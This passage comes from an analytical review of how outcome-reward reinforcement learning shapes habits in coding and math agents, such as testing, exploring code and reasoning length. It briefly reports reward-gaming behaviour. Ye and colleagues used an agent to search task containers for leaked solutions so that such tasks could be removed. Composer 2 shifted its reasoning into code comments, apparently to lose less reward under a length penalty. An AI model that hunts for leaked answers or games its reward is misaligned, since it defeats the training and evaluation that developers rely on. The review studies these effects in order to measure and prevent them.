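The difference of 183 points doesn't measure the value of the checks, because OpenAI had also trained o3 with much more computing power and on newer data. OpenAI also chose the 50 submissions for each problem from 1,024 attempts, taking those that had used the most computation. This helps only if longer deliberation is a sign of a better program, and OpenAI doesn't compare it with a random choice of 50. It also doesn't report how many attempts included a slow checking program, or how o3 performs without one.

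The results for o1-ioi are better evidence that checking helps. On problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, its rating was 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public examples raised this to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. At the olympiad, a random choice of 50 submissions would have scored 156 points on average, compared with 213 for the engineers' selection. These checks were imposed from outside, but they clearly helped a model closely related to o3. It is therefore plausible that checking also brought o3 more reward, and that outcome rewards strengthened the habit. But o3 may have started with some of this habit, because OpenAI had trained the earlier o1 to write and run code, and o1 used this to test its own solutions.

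DeepSWE-Preview was trained on real software projects with a 0/1 reward. Together AI reports that its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps. In an illustrative excerpt, after passing its own reproduction tests, the agent reviews the fix, thinks of edge cases such as other input types, writes a detailed script to test them, and looks for existing regression tests to run. Together AI says that the agent "seems to always try" to find these regression tests, but describes the examples it gives as anecdotes. It gives no figures for how often the starting model did the same.

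The training run was short, with 200 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 100,000 rollouts in total. Rare habits grow slowly at first, so a habit that became nearly universal in that time was probably not very rare when training began, although this also depends on the size of the updates. Some failed experiments suggest that the starting model mattered a lot. Training Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode turned off brought only limited improvement. Versions first trained to imitate rollouts from Anthropic's Claude models made no progress in 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

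The prompt could also account for the habits, since the prompts in *OmniCode* and in the work of Golubev and colleagues include much the same steps that Together AI observed. Agentica, which trained the agent with Together AI, tells users to run it with the system and task prompts from R2E-Gym. The code published by Jain and colleagues loads the agent's settings from a separate configuration file, so the model and reward alone are not enough to determine what instructions the agent received.

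If R2E-Gym's prompt also asks for these steps, training can at most have made the agent follow them more reliably or choose better edge cases. If the prompt only describes the task, the habits must have come from Qwen3's earlier training, the reward, or both. Together AI calls the habits emergent without considering the prompt's role. Testing that role would require running the starting model and the trained agent, each with the full prompt and with only a description of the bug.

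Commercial developers tend to disclose less. When the software company Cursor launched its first agent model, it wrote in a blog post, *Composer* (2025), that the model had learned "on its own" to perform complex searches, fix linter errors (problems flagged by a program that checks for suspicious or untidy code), and write and run unit tests. Cursor gives no counts or examples and does not name the starting model. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company started with an open-source model and trained it further before and during reinforcement learning. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, found no way to call the model directly on launch day, which made it harder for outsiders to test it with other prompts or tools.

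Cursor also used the reward to encourage the model to use its tools efficiently, do several things in parallel where possible, and avoid making claims without evidence. The last aim could promote testing, because an agent that loses reward for saying without proof that a bug is fixed has a reason to run a test first, even if the test has no effect on the patch. The phrase "on its own" therefore doesn't establish whether testing increased because it improved the code or because it supported what the agent told the user.

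Cursor was more open about the next version, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the starting model. Cursor continued pretraining that model on mostly code, then trained it briefly on targeted coding tasks before reinforcement learning. The reward took into account whether the code was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor added separate rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

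Cursor's team writes that a strong software agent must write its own tests, but presents this as a requirement of the job, not a measured result. In its evaluation on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug reports for code in several programming languages, the team put a short request to solve the issue before each report and gave no instructions about tests. Counting the tests the agent wrote would have shown how often it wrote them without being asked to in the task, although its system message might still have contained general advice about testing. The published result is the share of bugs the agent solved, 73.7%.

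### Why the agents think for longer

R1-Zero's lengthening responses are perhaps the best-known sign of a learned habit. The choice of optimiser probably contributed to the growth, although Guo and colleagues attribute it entirely to the model's own adaptation. They point out that PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, usually applies a small penalty at every token for departing from the starting model. These penalties add up over a long response, which may stop responses from growing. GRPO, the optimiser they used, applies the penalty differently. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its original behaviour. Under other settings, the same reward might have produced shorter reasoning.

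DeepSWE-Preview's deliberation changed less uniformly. Together AI reports that the agent often used about 2,000 tokens of thinking to locate a bug or plan a fix, but only 100 to 200 to search for a term or move through a file. This looks sensible, since a wrong diagnosis does far more harm than a clumsy search. But the figures describe the agent late in training or afterward. Qwen3-32B may already have thought longer about harder steps, and only a comparison with its first rollouts could show how much training changed the pattern.

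When Together AI raised the limit on a rollout from 16,000 tokens to 128,000, nearly all the improvement came before 32,000, and raising the limit further added at most two percentage points. This suggests that the agent seldom failed for lack of room to think, but it doesn't show whether the thinking it did was useful.

Together AI also argues that excluding rollouts that hit a limit, which it calls compact filtering, encourages testing. An agent can fix a bug without realising it. For example, it might have a correct patch after ten steps, then change unrelated files until its time runs out. If the final code still passes the tests, ordinary GRPO reinforces the aimless edits along with the fix. With the filter, a rollout can earn credit only if the agent ends it by submitting. Together AI reasons that this pushes the agent to test thoroughly so that it can be confident when it submits.

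To support the rule, Together AI trained the smaller Qwen3-14B with and without the filter, and reports that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse of the reward. This is evidence that the filter stabilises training, but the comparison didn't count how many tests the agent ran. The filter gives no direct advantage to careful agents, because a lucky guess submitted at once still earns the full reward. It keeps slow checks from counting as failures, but it might equally teach the agent to submit earlier.

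Cursor, by contrast, saw no benefit from excluding overlong rollouts in small trials for Composer 2, so it kept them in the update. Its team also cites mixed results from other groups, one of which found that the exclusion made outputs grow too quickly. If so, a rise in deliberation may come from the filter and would be weak evidence that longer thinking solves more problems.

To control length, Cursor subtracts a penalty from the reward:

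C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the agent's effort, including its thinking, tool calls, tool output and number of turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty for one more unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), so it falls as the rollout gets longer. With illustrative values of k = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the penalty for an extra unit is 1 at the start and a third of that once x reaches 80. An additional test run therefore adds a larger penalty on a quick task than late in a long one.

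Cursor chose this shape for the penalty so that Composer 2 would work quickly on easy requests and think longer about hard ones. It reports that the penalty also led the agent to make several tool calls in parallel. Together AI reports that DeepSWE-Preview also adjusts its thinking to difficulty, though for individual steps, and calls this habit emergent. The two agents' habits look similar, but Cursor built an incentive for the habit into Composer 2's reward.

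The choice of training tasks can also make an agent seem more deliberate. In the later stages of training, Cursor gave Composer 2 more of the tasks that took many turns and a lot of thinking. The average rollout would then become longer even if the agent handled each task as before. Average length is only evidence of a change in the agent's habits if the mix of tasks stays the same or the developers measure it on a fixed set.

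### Habits that nobody wanted

Developers also report habits they had to remove. These reports are useful evidence because removing a habit usually means changing the training and observing the effect.

In early experiments by Wei and colleagues, each prompt included only the files that the human developer had changed. Editing every file shown was therefore always right during training, and the model learned this habit. It kept editing every file even when the prompt also contained files that needed no changes. To counter this, the researchers used another Llama model to pick out related but unmodified files, and added them to the training prompts.

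It is fairly clear that the model learned this poor habit because the training data led the reward to favour it. The researchers could address the problem by changing the prompts, without changing the reward formula. They don't report how often the model edited unnecessary files before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

R1-Zero also had an unwanted habit of sometimes mixing English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. Guo and colleagues suspect that this came from the base model's training data, which were mostly in those two languages. When they trained R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. They tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. With the reward, its mathematics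 scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly.

In this experiment, mixing languages became more common under a reward that was supposed to depend on correct answers, yet suppressing it lowered scores very little. The habit may have developed mostly by drift, with no strong reward for or against it, or it may have helped slightly with coding. If the developers had only watched it grow alongside the scores, they could easily have mistaken it for a useful strategy. The same could be true of habits that seem more sensible, such as rereading a file or restating a plan.

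During Composer 2's training, Cursor noticed that the model had started to write long chains of reasoning into code comments. At other times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor introduces extra rewards when it sees such behaviour. It doesn't explain where the long comments came from, but one possible cause is the length penalty, which weights thinking and the text of tool calls differently. If thinking is penalised more heavily, an agent can lose less reward by moving its reasoning into an edit.

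Rewards for style and behaviour can also strengthen trivial habits, because GRPO divides each rollout's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all eight rollouts fix a bug, but seven receive a reward of 1.00 and one receives 0.99 because of a slightly awkward tool call. The division gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only failure in the group. Cursor's team recognised this problem and left out the division, so the awkward rollout has an advantage of about −0.009, compared with −0.875 for a lone failure. With the division, an agent that already solves most of its training tasks could be shaped largely by tiny differences in style and behaviour.

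### From a habit to its cause

A single excerpt can show that a habit occurs. OpenAI's example shows that o3 can check a fast program against a slow one, and Together AI's shows that DeepSWE-Preview sometimes tests edge cases. An excerpt doesn't show how frequently a model does these things, so it can't support words such as "often" or "always". Developers also choose which rollouts to publish and have reason to prefer impressive ones, so the behavior in a published example might be rare.

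Outsiders can sometimes correct for this. Together AI and its partners released the agent along with their code, data, and training and evaluation logs, so others can take a random sample of the logs and count how often a habit appears. Outsiders can't do the same for the training of OpenAI's o3 or Cursor's Composer.

It is harder to show why a habit grew, because an agent can improve at many things during a training run. DeepSWE-Preview's higher score doesn't show that testing helped raise it.

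During Cursor's reinforcement learning run for Composer 2, both the average score and the best result from several attempts improved. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing successful approaches more common. That effect alone should raise the average but leave the best result about the same, so Cursor concludes that the agent also became able to solve a wider range of problems.

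The result is less decisive than it looks, because a rare ability may not show up in several attempts. If the starting model solves a certain bug in one attempt out of 1,000, it has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to about 81%. The model would appear to have gained a new ability, even if training had only made an existing approach more common. The same applies to a checking habit that the starting model showed once in a thousand rollouts.

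Composer 2's summaries are better supported than most of the habits in these reports, because Cursor compared them with an alternative. When a task outgrows the context window, the agent summarises its work so far and continues from the summary, often several times on hard tasks. Training applies the final reward to everything the agent wrote, including the summaries, so it strengthens those that preserve what the agent needs later. Cursor reports that this method leads to fewer errors and uses far fewer tokens than one in which a separate prompt produces the summary. This suggests that learning to summarise was useful, although the practice of summarising came from the system's design rather than from training.

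Comparing how often DeepSWE-Preview tests its work before and after training would be simple, because the starting model (Qwen3-32B), the finished agent and its scaffold are all publicly available. Anyone with enough computing power could run both models on the same bugs with the same prompt and count the rollouts that include a reproduction script, an edge-case test or a regression run. If the starting model already did these things in most of its rollouts, the reward would explain little of the agent's testing. If the finished agent did them much more often, the next step would be to stop it from running its tests and see whether it solved fewer bugs.

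## Counts of habits as training proceeds

Several groups have compared how often each habit appears in other agents at different points in training, using either saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, or rollouts from the beginning and end of a run. After training, the agents usually read more code before editing and check their work somewhat more. But some habits grow much more than others, some agents need fewer steps, and in one experiment an outcome reward almost eliminated tool use.

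The fullest counts come from Ye and colleagues, who trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. For each training task, an agent deletes a working feature from an open-source project and describes what the feature should do. MiMo-V2.5 then has to write it again. The 5,545 tasks come from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. Hidden tests check the new code against the behaviour of the original, and the reward is 1 or 0. During training with GRPO, the pass rate on 200 separate tasks of the same kind rose from 35.0% to 44.7%.

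### Turning a habit into a number

Ye and colleagues measure exploration by counting the distinct read and search requests an agent makes before its first edit. Opening the same lines of a file twice counts as one request.

Their measure of self-verification counts only distinct checking commands run after the last edit. The calendar agent ran its reproduction script twice and the date tests twice, but it would score 1 because it made its last edit just before the final test run.

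The third measure is the share of its code that the agent drafts in its reasoning before writing it to a file. The researchers take 16-character fragments from the code, starting a new one every four characters, and calculate the share that appeared in the preceding reasoning. This share could rise simply because the agent's reasoning gets longer, which gives each fragment more text to match.

| Tasks | Reads and searches before first edit | Share of code drafted in reasoning | Distinct checks after last edit | Turns |
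|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 27.2 → 40.1 | 0.36 → 0.63 | 2.03 → 2.53 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing reported issues) | 23.1 → 35.5 | 0.30 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (building whole programs) | 55.7 → 83.6 | 0.11 → 0.36 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 11.9 → 16.8 | – | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

The last three rows cover benchmarks that the researchers kept out of training. Exploration rose by 40% to 55% on all three, so the agent did not learn it only for rebuilding deleted features. Checking rose by 30% on Terminal-Bench but by only 6% on ProgramBench, even though the share of ProgramBench programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Such a small increase in the variety of final checks can hardly explain that improvement. The agent may have tested more or better while it was still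 building the program, which this measure does not include.

The kind of task probably influenced which habits became more common. The researchers removed each project's own tests for the deleted feature, so an agent had to write its own checks to test its new code. The tasks also had no bug to reproduce, so these training counts can't show whether outcome rewards teach an agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it.

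Averages can also change because the mix of attempts changes. The training method in *FC-SWE* gives the agent a second attempt at a bug only if the first one fails. Suppose that first attempts always contain two checks and second attempts always contain four. If 60% of first attempts fail, the average is 2.75 checks per attempt. If the agent improves and only 30% fail, the average drops to about 2.46, even though the agent checks as much as before in each kind of attempt.

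A changing mix of tasks has a similar effect. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent in five rounds and generated new tasks for each. Bug fixes made up 85.2% of the tasks in the first round and 40.7% in the last. That drop alone would probably have lowered the share of rollouts with a reproduction script. Kim and colleagues also suspect that their agent lost some habits it picked up in early rounds. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss those habits.

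### Whether rollouts with checks pass more often

Ye and colleagues compared rollouts by the same checkpoint on the same task. Rollouts in which the agent wrote and ran its own check had a pass rate 4.2 percentage points higher than rollouts without one (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6 points).

Comparing all rollouts with and without checks would give much weaker evidence. Some tasks may be easy both to test and to solve. Rollouts from later checkpoints also include checks more often and pass more often, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Suppose 40% of rollouts from an early checkpoint include a check and 35% pass, while 80% from a late checkpoint include a check and 45% pass, and checking has no effect. If we pool equal numbers of rollouts from the two, 41.7% of those with a check pass, compared with 37.5% of those without. Mixing checkpoints produces this entire 4.2-point gap. Comparing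 rollouts within the same task and checkpoint removes this source of error.

Correcting for the task and the model can greatly change how useful a habit appears. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well finished agents speed up programs, agents succeeded in 37.1% of runs where they timed the program without profiling it, and in 11.5% of runs where they did no timing. After the correction, the difference in reward was only 4.4 points (confidence interval −4.0 to 12.8), so timing may not have helped at all.

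Checking may not cause the gap that Ye and colleagues found, even within one task and checkpoint. An agent whose attempt is already going well has more opportunity to write a check and is more likely to pass anyway. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to prevent the check in some randomly chosen rollouts.

Even if checking caused the whole 4.2 points, and the share of rollouts with a self-written check rose from zero to 100% during training, this would account for less than half of the 9.7 points that the agent gained on the separate tasks. The real change in checking was surely smaller, although this calculation leaves out any gain from better checks.

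Exploration has an even weaker link to success. Rollouts with more exploration than the median for their checkpoint passed only 0.7 points more often than the rest, with an interval from −1.9 to 3.7. For drafting, the difference was 1.95 points, and the interval just included zero. During training, exploration rose by 47% and drafting by 76%, while the number of final checks, the habit most clearly associated with passing, rose by only 25%. Perhaps an agent needs to read a certain amount of the code but gains nothing from reading more, in which case splitting rollouts at the median would hide the benefit. Exploration may also have grown partly for reasons other than its usefulness.

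### Removing leaked solutions

Leaks could be one reason the count of reads and searches goes up. If a copy of the deleted feature remains somewhere in the container, training will reward the agent for searching for it.

To prevent this, Ye and colleagues deleted compiled files, cached copies and anything left behind by the agents that built the task. They then had an agent try to cheat by searching everything the solver could see, including installed copies of the same project. The agent logged the commands and outputs behind each suspected leak, and a separate review compared this evidence with the original solution and the hidden tests. If the review confirmed that an agent could use the leak to avoid the work, the researchers rejected the task. These steps make it less likely that the rise in exploration comes from hunting for answers, but the review could catch only the leaks that the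 searching agent found.

The researchers also looked for faulty tests. A coding agent tried each task four times, and a reviewing agent judged whether each solution met the written requirements. When the test results differed from the reviewer's judgment, the researchers investigated and rejected the task if its tests were at fault.

The model trained on the 5,545 filtered tasks scored higher than the same model trained on about 8,000 tasks that had been neither cleaned nor filtered. The difference was 4.5 points on the separate tasks, 4.6 points on DeepSWE (a 2026 benchmark unrelated to the agent DeepSWE-Preview), and 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro. Even 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than the 8,000 unfiltered ones.

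This comparison measures scores, not habits. It also combines several kinds of cleaning and filtering, so it can't show how much the leaks mattered. Counting the reads and searches in both training runs would show whether exploration rose much faster on the unfiltered tasks. If it did, leaked solutions would be a likely reason.

### Reproducing, rereading and recovering

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report what may be the only published count, at both the start and end of training, of how often a model reproduces a bug before fixing it. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a 0/1 reward and a close relative of GRPO. With the OpenHands SDK scaffold, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. A rule-based program then scanned 420 rollouts from each end of the run.

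Rollouts also grew from an average of 46.6 turns to 83.1, and a longer rollout has more opportunities to include any given action at least once. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of what the extra length alone would produce if the agent had the same chance of performing the action on every turn throughout training.

| Share of rollouts in which the agent | Early | Late | Expected from length alone |
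|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% | 12% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% | 97% |
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% | 91% |

Reproduction became more common but stayed rare, rising from about 28 rollouts to about 47. This increase is a little over twice the standard error if the rollouts are independent, but they probably aren't, because the model attempted each task eight times and attempts at the same task tend to be similar. A longer run might have produced a larger change, because reproduction was rare at the start and an outcome reward strengthens rare habits slowly.

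Reproduction and testing increased no more than the extra length of the rollouts would predict, and only rereading grew faster than that. The extra length didn't necessarily come first, because an agent that tests more also takes more turns. These figures support the claim that the agent runs tests in more of its rollouts, but not that it has become more inclined to run them. Counts per turn or per edit would help to show whether it has.

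Du and colleagues also found that late in training, the agent looked at 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. Over the same run, the share of validation attempts in which the agent edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0%. The two changes are consistent, since an agent that reads more should be better at finding the right place to edit. This is stronger evidence that exploration helps than the within-task comparison by Ye and colleagues, but it is still only two trends in the same run.

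No study appears to have counted backtracking at successive checkpoints of a coding agent. The closest figure Du and colleagues report is for recovery. Among rollouts in which a command failed, the share that went on to solve the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. However, an agent can recover from a failed command by correcting a typing mistake, so this is weak evidence of whether it abandons bad ideas. The share of validation attempts that used up their budget repeating a pattern without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, so in a small but growing share of attempts the agent failed to backtrack when it should have. The researchers infer this category from repetition and consider it less reliable than the count of wrong files.

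Some forms of backtracking would be easy to count. *Accelerate Bench* identifies where an agent restores or selects an earlier version of its program, and finds this in 206 of 480 runs. The same method would work on rollouts from different stages of training, at least for agents that save their versions.

### Why some runs become longer and others shorter

Du and colleagues found that most of the extra length came from additional turns. Tokens per turn rose by only 17%, whereas DeepSWE-Preview produced less reasoning at each step as training went on. They also found that the share of the model's output outside its tool calls, which is mostly reasoning, rose from 22% to 39%. They measured this on a fixed set of 120 tasks, so a changing mix of tasks can't explain the increase.

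How much responses grew depended heavily on the scaffold. With the same model and training tasks, the average response grew from about 43,500 tokens to 90,900 with OpenHands SDK, but from about 41,000 to 51,000 with Anthropic's Claude Code. The reward alone therefore does not explain a rise in deliberation.

*SWE-Master* (2026) compares an agent after reinforcement learning with the version trained only by imitation. After reinforcement learning, the agent ran more commands, made more edits, and often worked for 120 to 140 turns, close to its limit, while the imitation-only version tended to submit sooner. The paper interprets this as more active debugging through repeated tests. That is plausible, but the command count also includes uses of the terminal other than testing.

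Other agents took fewer steps after training. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median rollout fell from 150 steps to 98 on the DeepSWE benchmark and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, while scores improved. Ye and colleagues' agent also used fewer turns on ProgramBench, though more on the other two benchmarks. A shorter rollout is not necessarily less careful, because an agent that plans better may need fewer repairs.

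Limits on the length of a rollout can create habits. The agent in *CUA-Gym* (2026) operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. During training, its tool calls per step rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its rollouts became 33% to 45% shorter for the same level of performance. The paper calls this habit of combining actions emergent, but traces it to the fixed budget of steps, since rollouts that finish within the budget earn more reward than those that run out of steps.

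### What the cold start changed

Two projects from early 2025 tracked similar habits in models solving math problems. The models could write a short program partway through an answer, see the output and continue. Both projects rewarded the model only for a correct final answer, but just one used a cold start.

In *TORL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, the larger with seven billion parameters. Within 100 training steps, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the programs ran without errors. They used no demonstrations before this training, but their prompt asked the model to combine its reasoning with programs. The model already did so in 40% of answers at the start, so the reward made an existing habit more common.

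Li and colleagues also tracked what share of the code the model wrote before its final answer. Code written after the answer served only to check it. The share written before the answer rose during training. They count this as a gain in efficiency, but it also means that a smaller share of the model's code went to checking finished answers.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, gave their 32-billion-parameter model a cold start by training it to imitate written solutions in which programs and their outputs replaced the hand calculations. During reinforcement learning, they measured the model's habits at each saved checkpoint on the same competition problems. By the end, nearly 98% of answers contained code, the programs were almost five times as long, and the model wrote its first program earlier in the answer. The average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Most of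 the drop came early, and answers then grew slightly. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to programs replacing long calculations, as they had in the cold-start solutions.

Both papers give examples of models correcting their own faulty programs, but neither counts how often this happens. In the example from Li and colleagues, the model runs a program, reads the error message, and runs a corrected version. Their default setting allowed only one program run per answer, so in most of their training the model could not have seen whether a correction worked. Feng and colleagues say their cold start contained no examples chosen to teach self-correction. Their example may therefore be better evidence of a habit learned without demonstrations, though the model could have seen much corrected code in pretraining.

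Comparing the two projects can't isolate the effect of the cold start, because they also used different models, prompts and optimisers. The results of the ReTool method also depend on the model. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which increasingly answered without tools even as its training accuracy improved.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, varied the cold start while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. Their model answered questions about images and could zoom in or run Python. They prepared three sets of 2,000 demonstrations, in which the examples with tools contained one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. They then trained each version on the same questions and rewarded only correct answers.

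| Tool calls per demonstration with tools | Answers using tools, before → after | Effect of tools on accuracy before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68% → 75% | −0.3 points | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 59% → 21% | −14.7 points | 67.7% |
| Four or more | 51% → 5% | −20.1 points | 66.2% |

The same reward made tool use more common in one version and nearly eliminated it in another, while the final accuracy was almost the same. Reinforcement learning probably reduced tool use in the two versions trained on more tool calls because, after the cold start, they did much worse with tools than without them (third column). Hu and colleagues suggest that these versions used tools badly because their demonstrations contained little reasoning before each call. The average was 161 tokens in the set with the most calls and 623 in the set with the fewest. When they kept only the quarter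 of the many-call training text with the most reasoning before each call, the final model did better on all five benchmarks.

The version that learned to use tools more often used them in three quarters of its answers by the end of training, but its accuracy stayed at 67.7% when the researchers took the tools away.

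## Experiments on where the habits come from

That experiment on image questions kept the reward fixed and changed the model that reinforcement learning started from. Others have varied the starting model, what earned the reward, or the optimiser. Most of this work dates from 2025 and uses small models and mathematics problems, which are easy to grade.

### Two models and a number puzzle

In the game Countdown, a player combines numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama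 about 30%.

The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label four habits in the written solutions: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, which showed little sign of them even after training.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these habits, so Gandhi and colleagues tested the habits' effect on Llama alone. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, briefly trained Llama to imitate them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when the examples included backtracking. When the examples contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so writing longer responses was not enough by itself.

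In another version of the experiment, every example that Llama imitated had a wrong answer but showed the right habits. Llama then did as well as it had after imitating correct solutions. It apparently needed the cold start to provide a way of searching, which the reward could then strengthen. The experiment doesn't show that an outcome reward can create this way of searching, because Claude's examples had already supplied it.

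When the cold-start examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. But subgoal setting and working backwards each persisted when the examples combined them only with backtracking. Whether a habit lasts through training can therefore depend on which other habits the model starts with.

The researchers also gave Llama extra pretraining on one of two sets of mathematical text, each with 8.3 million tokens. One set was rich in the four habits and the other had hardly any, and the researchers used a single model to rewrite both into the same format. Llama matched Qwen after training on the first set, but improved little after the second. Since the two sets had the same format and amount of text, the habits are the likely cause of the difference.

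Features of a starting model other than its habits matter too. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same Llama model extra mathematical pretraining without selecting for habits, and its gains from reinforcement learning also grew.

| Starting model | Average score before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With extra mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
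| With that text, then joined questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The version with the lowest starting score gained the most, so a starting score can be a poor predictor of how much training will help.

Early in the Countdown runs, Qwen wrote out its checks in words, for example that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until one worked. A program that measures verification by searching for words such as "check" would record a decline, even though the model was still testing candidates.

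### Growth under a random reward

If a habit grows because it earns reward, it should stop growing when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards, three of which ignored correctness or rewarded wrong answers. The table gives the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

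| Reward | Answers that received a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Those matching a common but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, picked by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with a box around the final result | 13.8 |

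The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain that rewards based on true answers did. But among other model families, the OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under the uninformative rewards and improved substantially only with true answers, and the Llama models seldom benefited from uninformative rewards.

Qwen2.5-Math has an unusual habit that may explain part of this difference. It often writes Python code in the middle of a solution and predicts the output without running the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Under every uninformative reward, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

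This change in the mix explains only part of the gain. With 65% of answers using code, the two accuracies imply an overall score of 49.4%. The score would be 57.6% at 90%, and 60.9% if every answer used code. A gain of 21.4 points takes the model to about 71%, so about ten points or more must come from something else, such as better reasoning within the code, fewer badly formatted answers, or recall of problems the model had seen.

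The habit grew even though random rewards should have had no average effect on it, since answers with and without code pass equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the growth to clipping, a limit in GRPO that keeps the model from changing too much. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. With clipping, it ignores further pushes on a token once the token's probability has moved by a set proportion in the direction of the push.

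Suppose the limit is 20% of a token's starting probability. For a token at 90%, the limit never blocks upward pushes, because the upper limit would be 108%, but downward pushes stop counting at 72%. For a token at 10%, the limits are 12% and 8%, and its probability can reach both. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but the limit removes only downward pushes for the 90% token, so on balance the model does more of what it already tended to do.

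Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, describes a test of this explanation in the Interconnects article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The team repeated the random-reward training without clipping, and the result was consistent with the explanation. Lambert adds that amplifying the habit raises scores only because the habit happens to suit the problems.

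Clipping doesn't explain why rewarding wrong answers helped, since that reward isn't random. The reward may have helped by also favouring tidy formatting, because an answer can match a wrong label only if the grader can parse it.

Other researchers doubt that clipping explains even the results with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. It finds that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. It also reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that Qwen's peculiarities don't fully explain the gains.

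*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards brought stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this explanation. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points, but on the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

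*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and links certain layers of the network to a switch from reasoning to recall. But it treats any question that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked. This assumes much of the conclusion, because a model that had learned to reason better would also correctly answer some questions it had previously got wrong. *Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

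The choice of prompt can also inflate the apparent gain. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's standard prompt, and almost nothing with the prompt used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their version trained with reinforcement learning averaged 51.4%, a gain of about 13 points over the bare-question score or 25 over the standard-prompt score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise compared scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

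These objections don't overturn the finding that reasoning in code became much more common even though the reward didn't measure whether it worked. A rising count during training therefore isn't enough to show that a habit helps. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards as a routine control. For a coding agent, this would mean giving random rewards to the same model on the same bugs and counting its own tests. Only growth beyond what occurs in this control run could be attributed to the hidden tests.

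### Reflection before any reward

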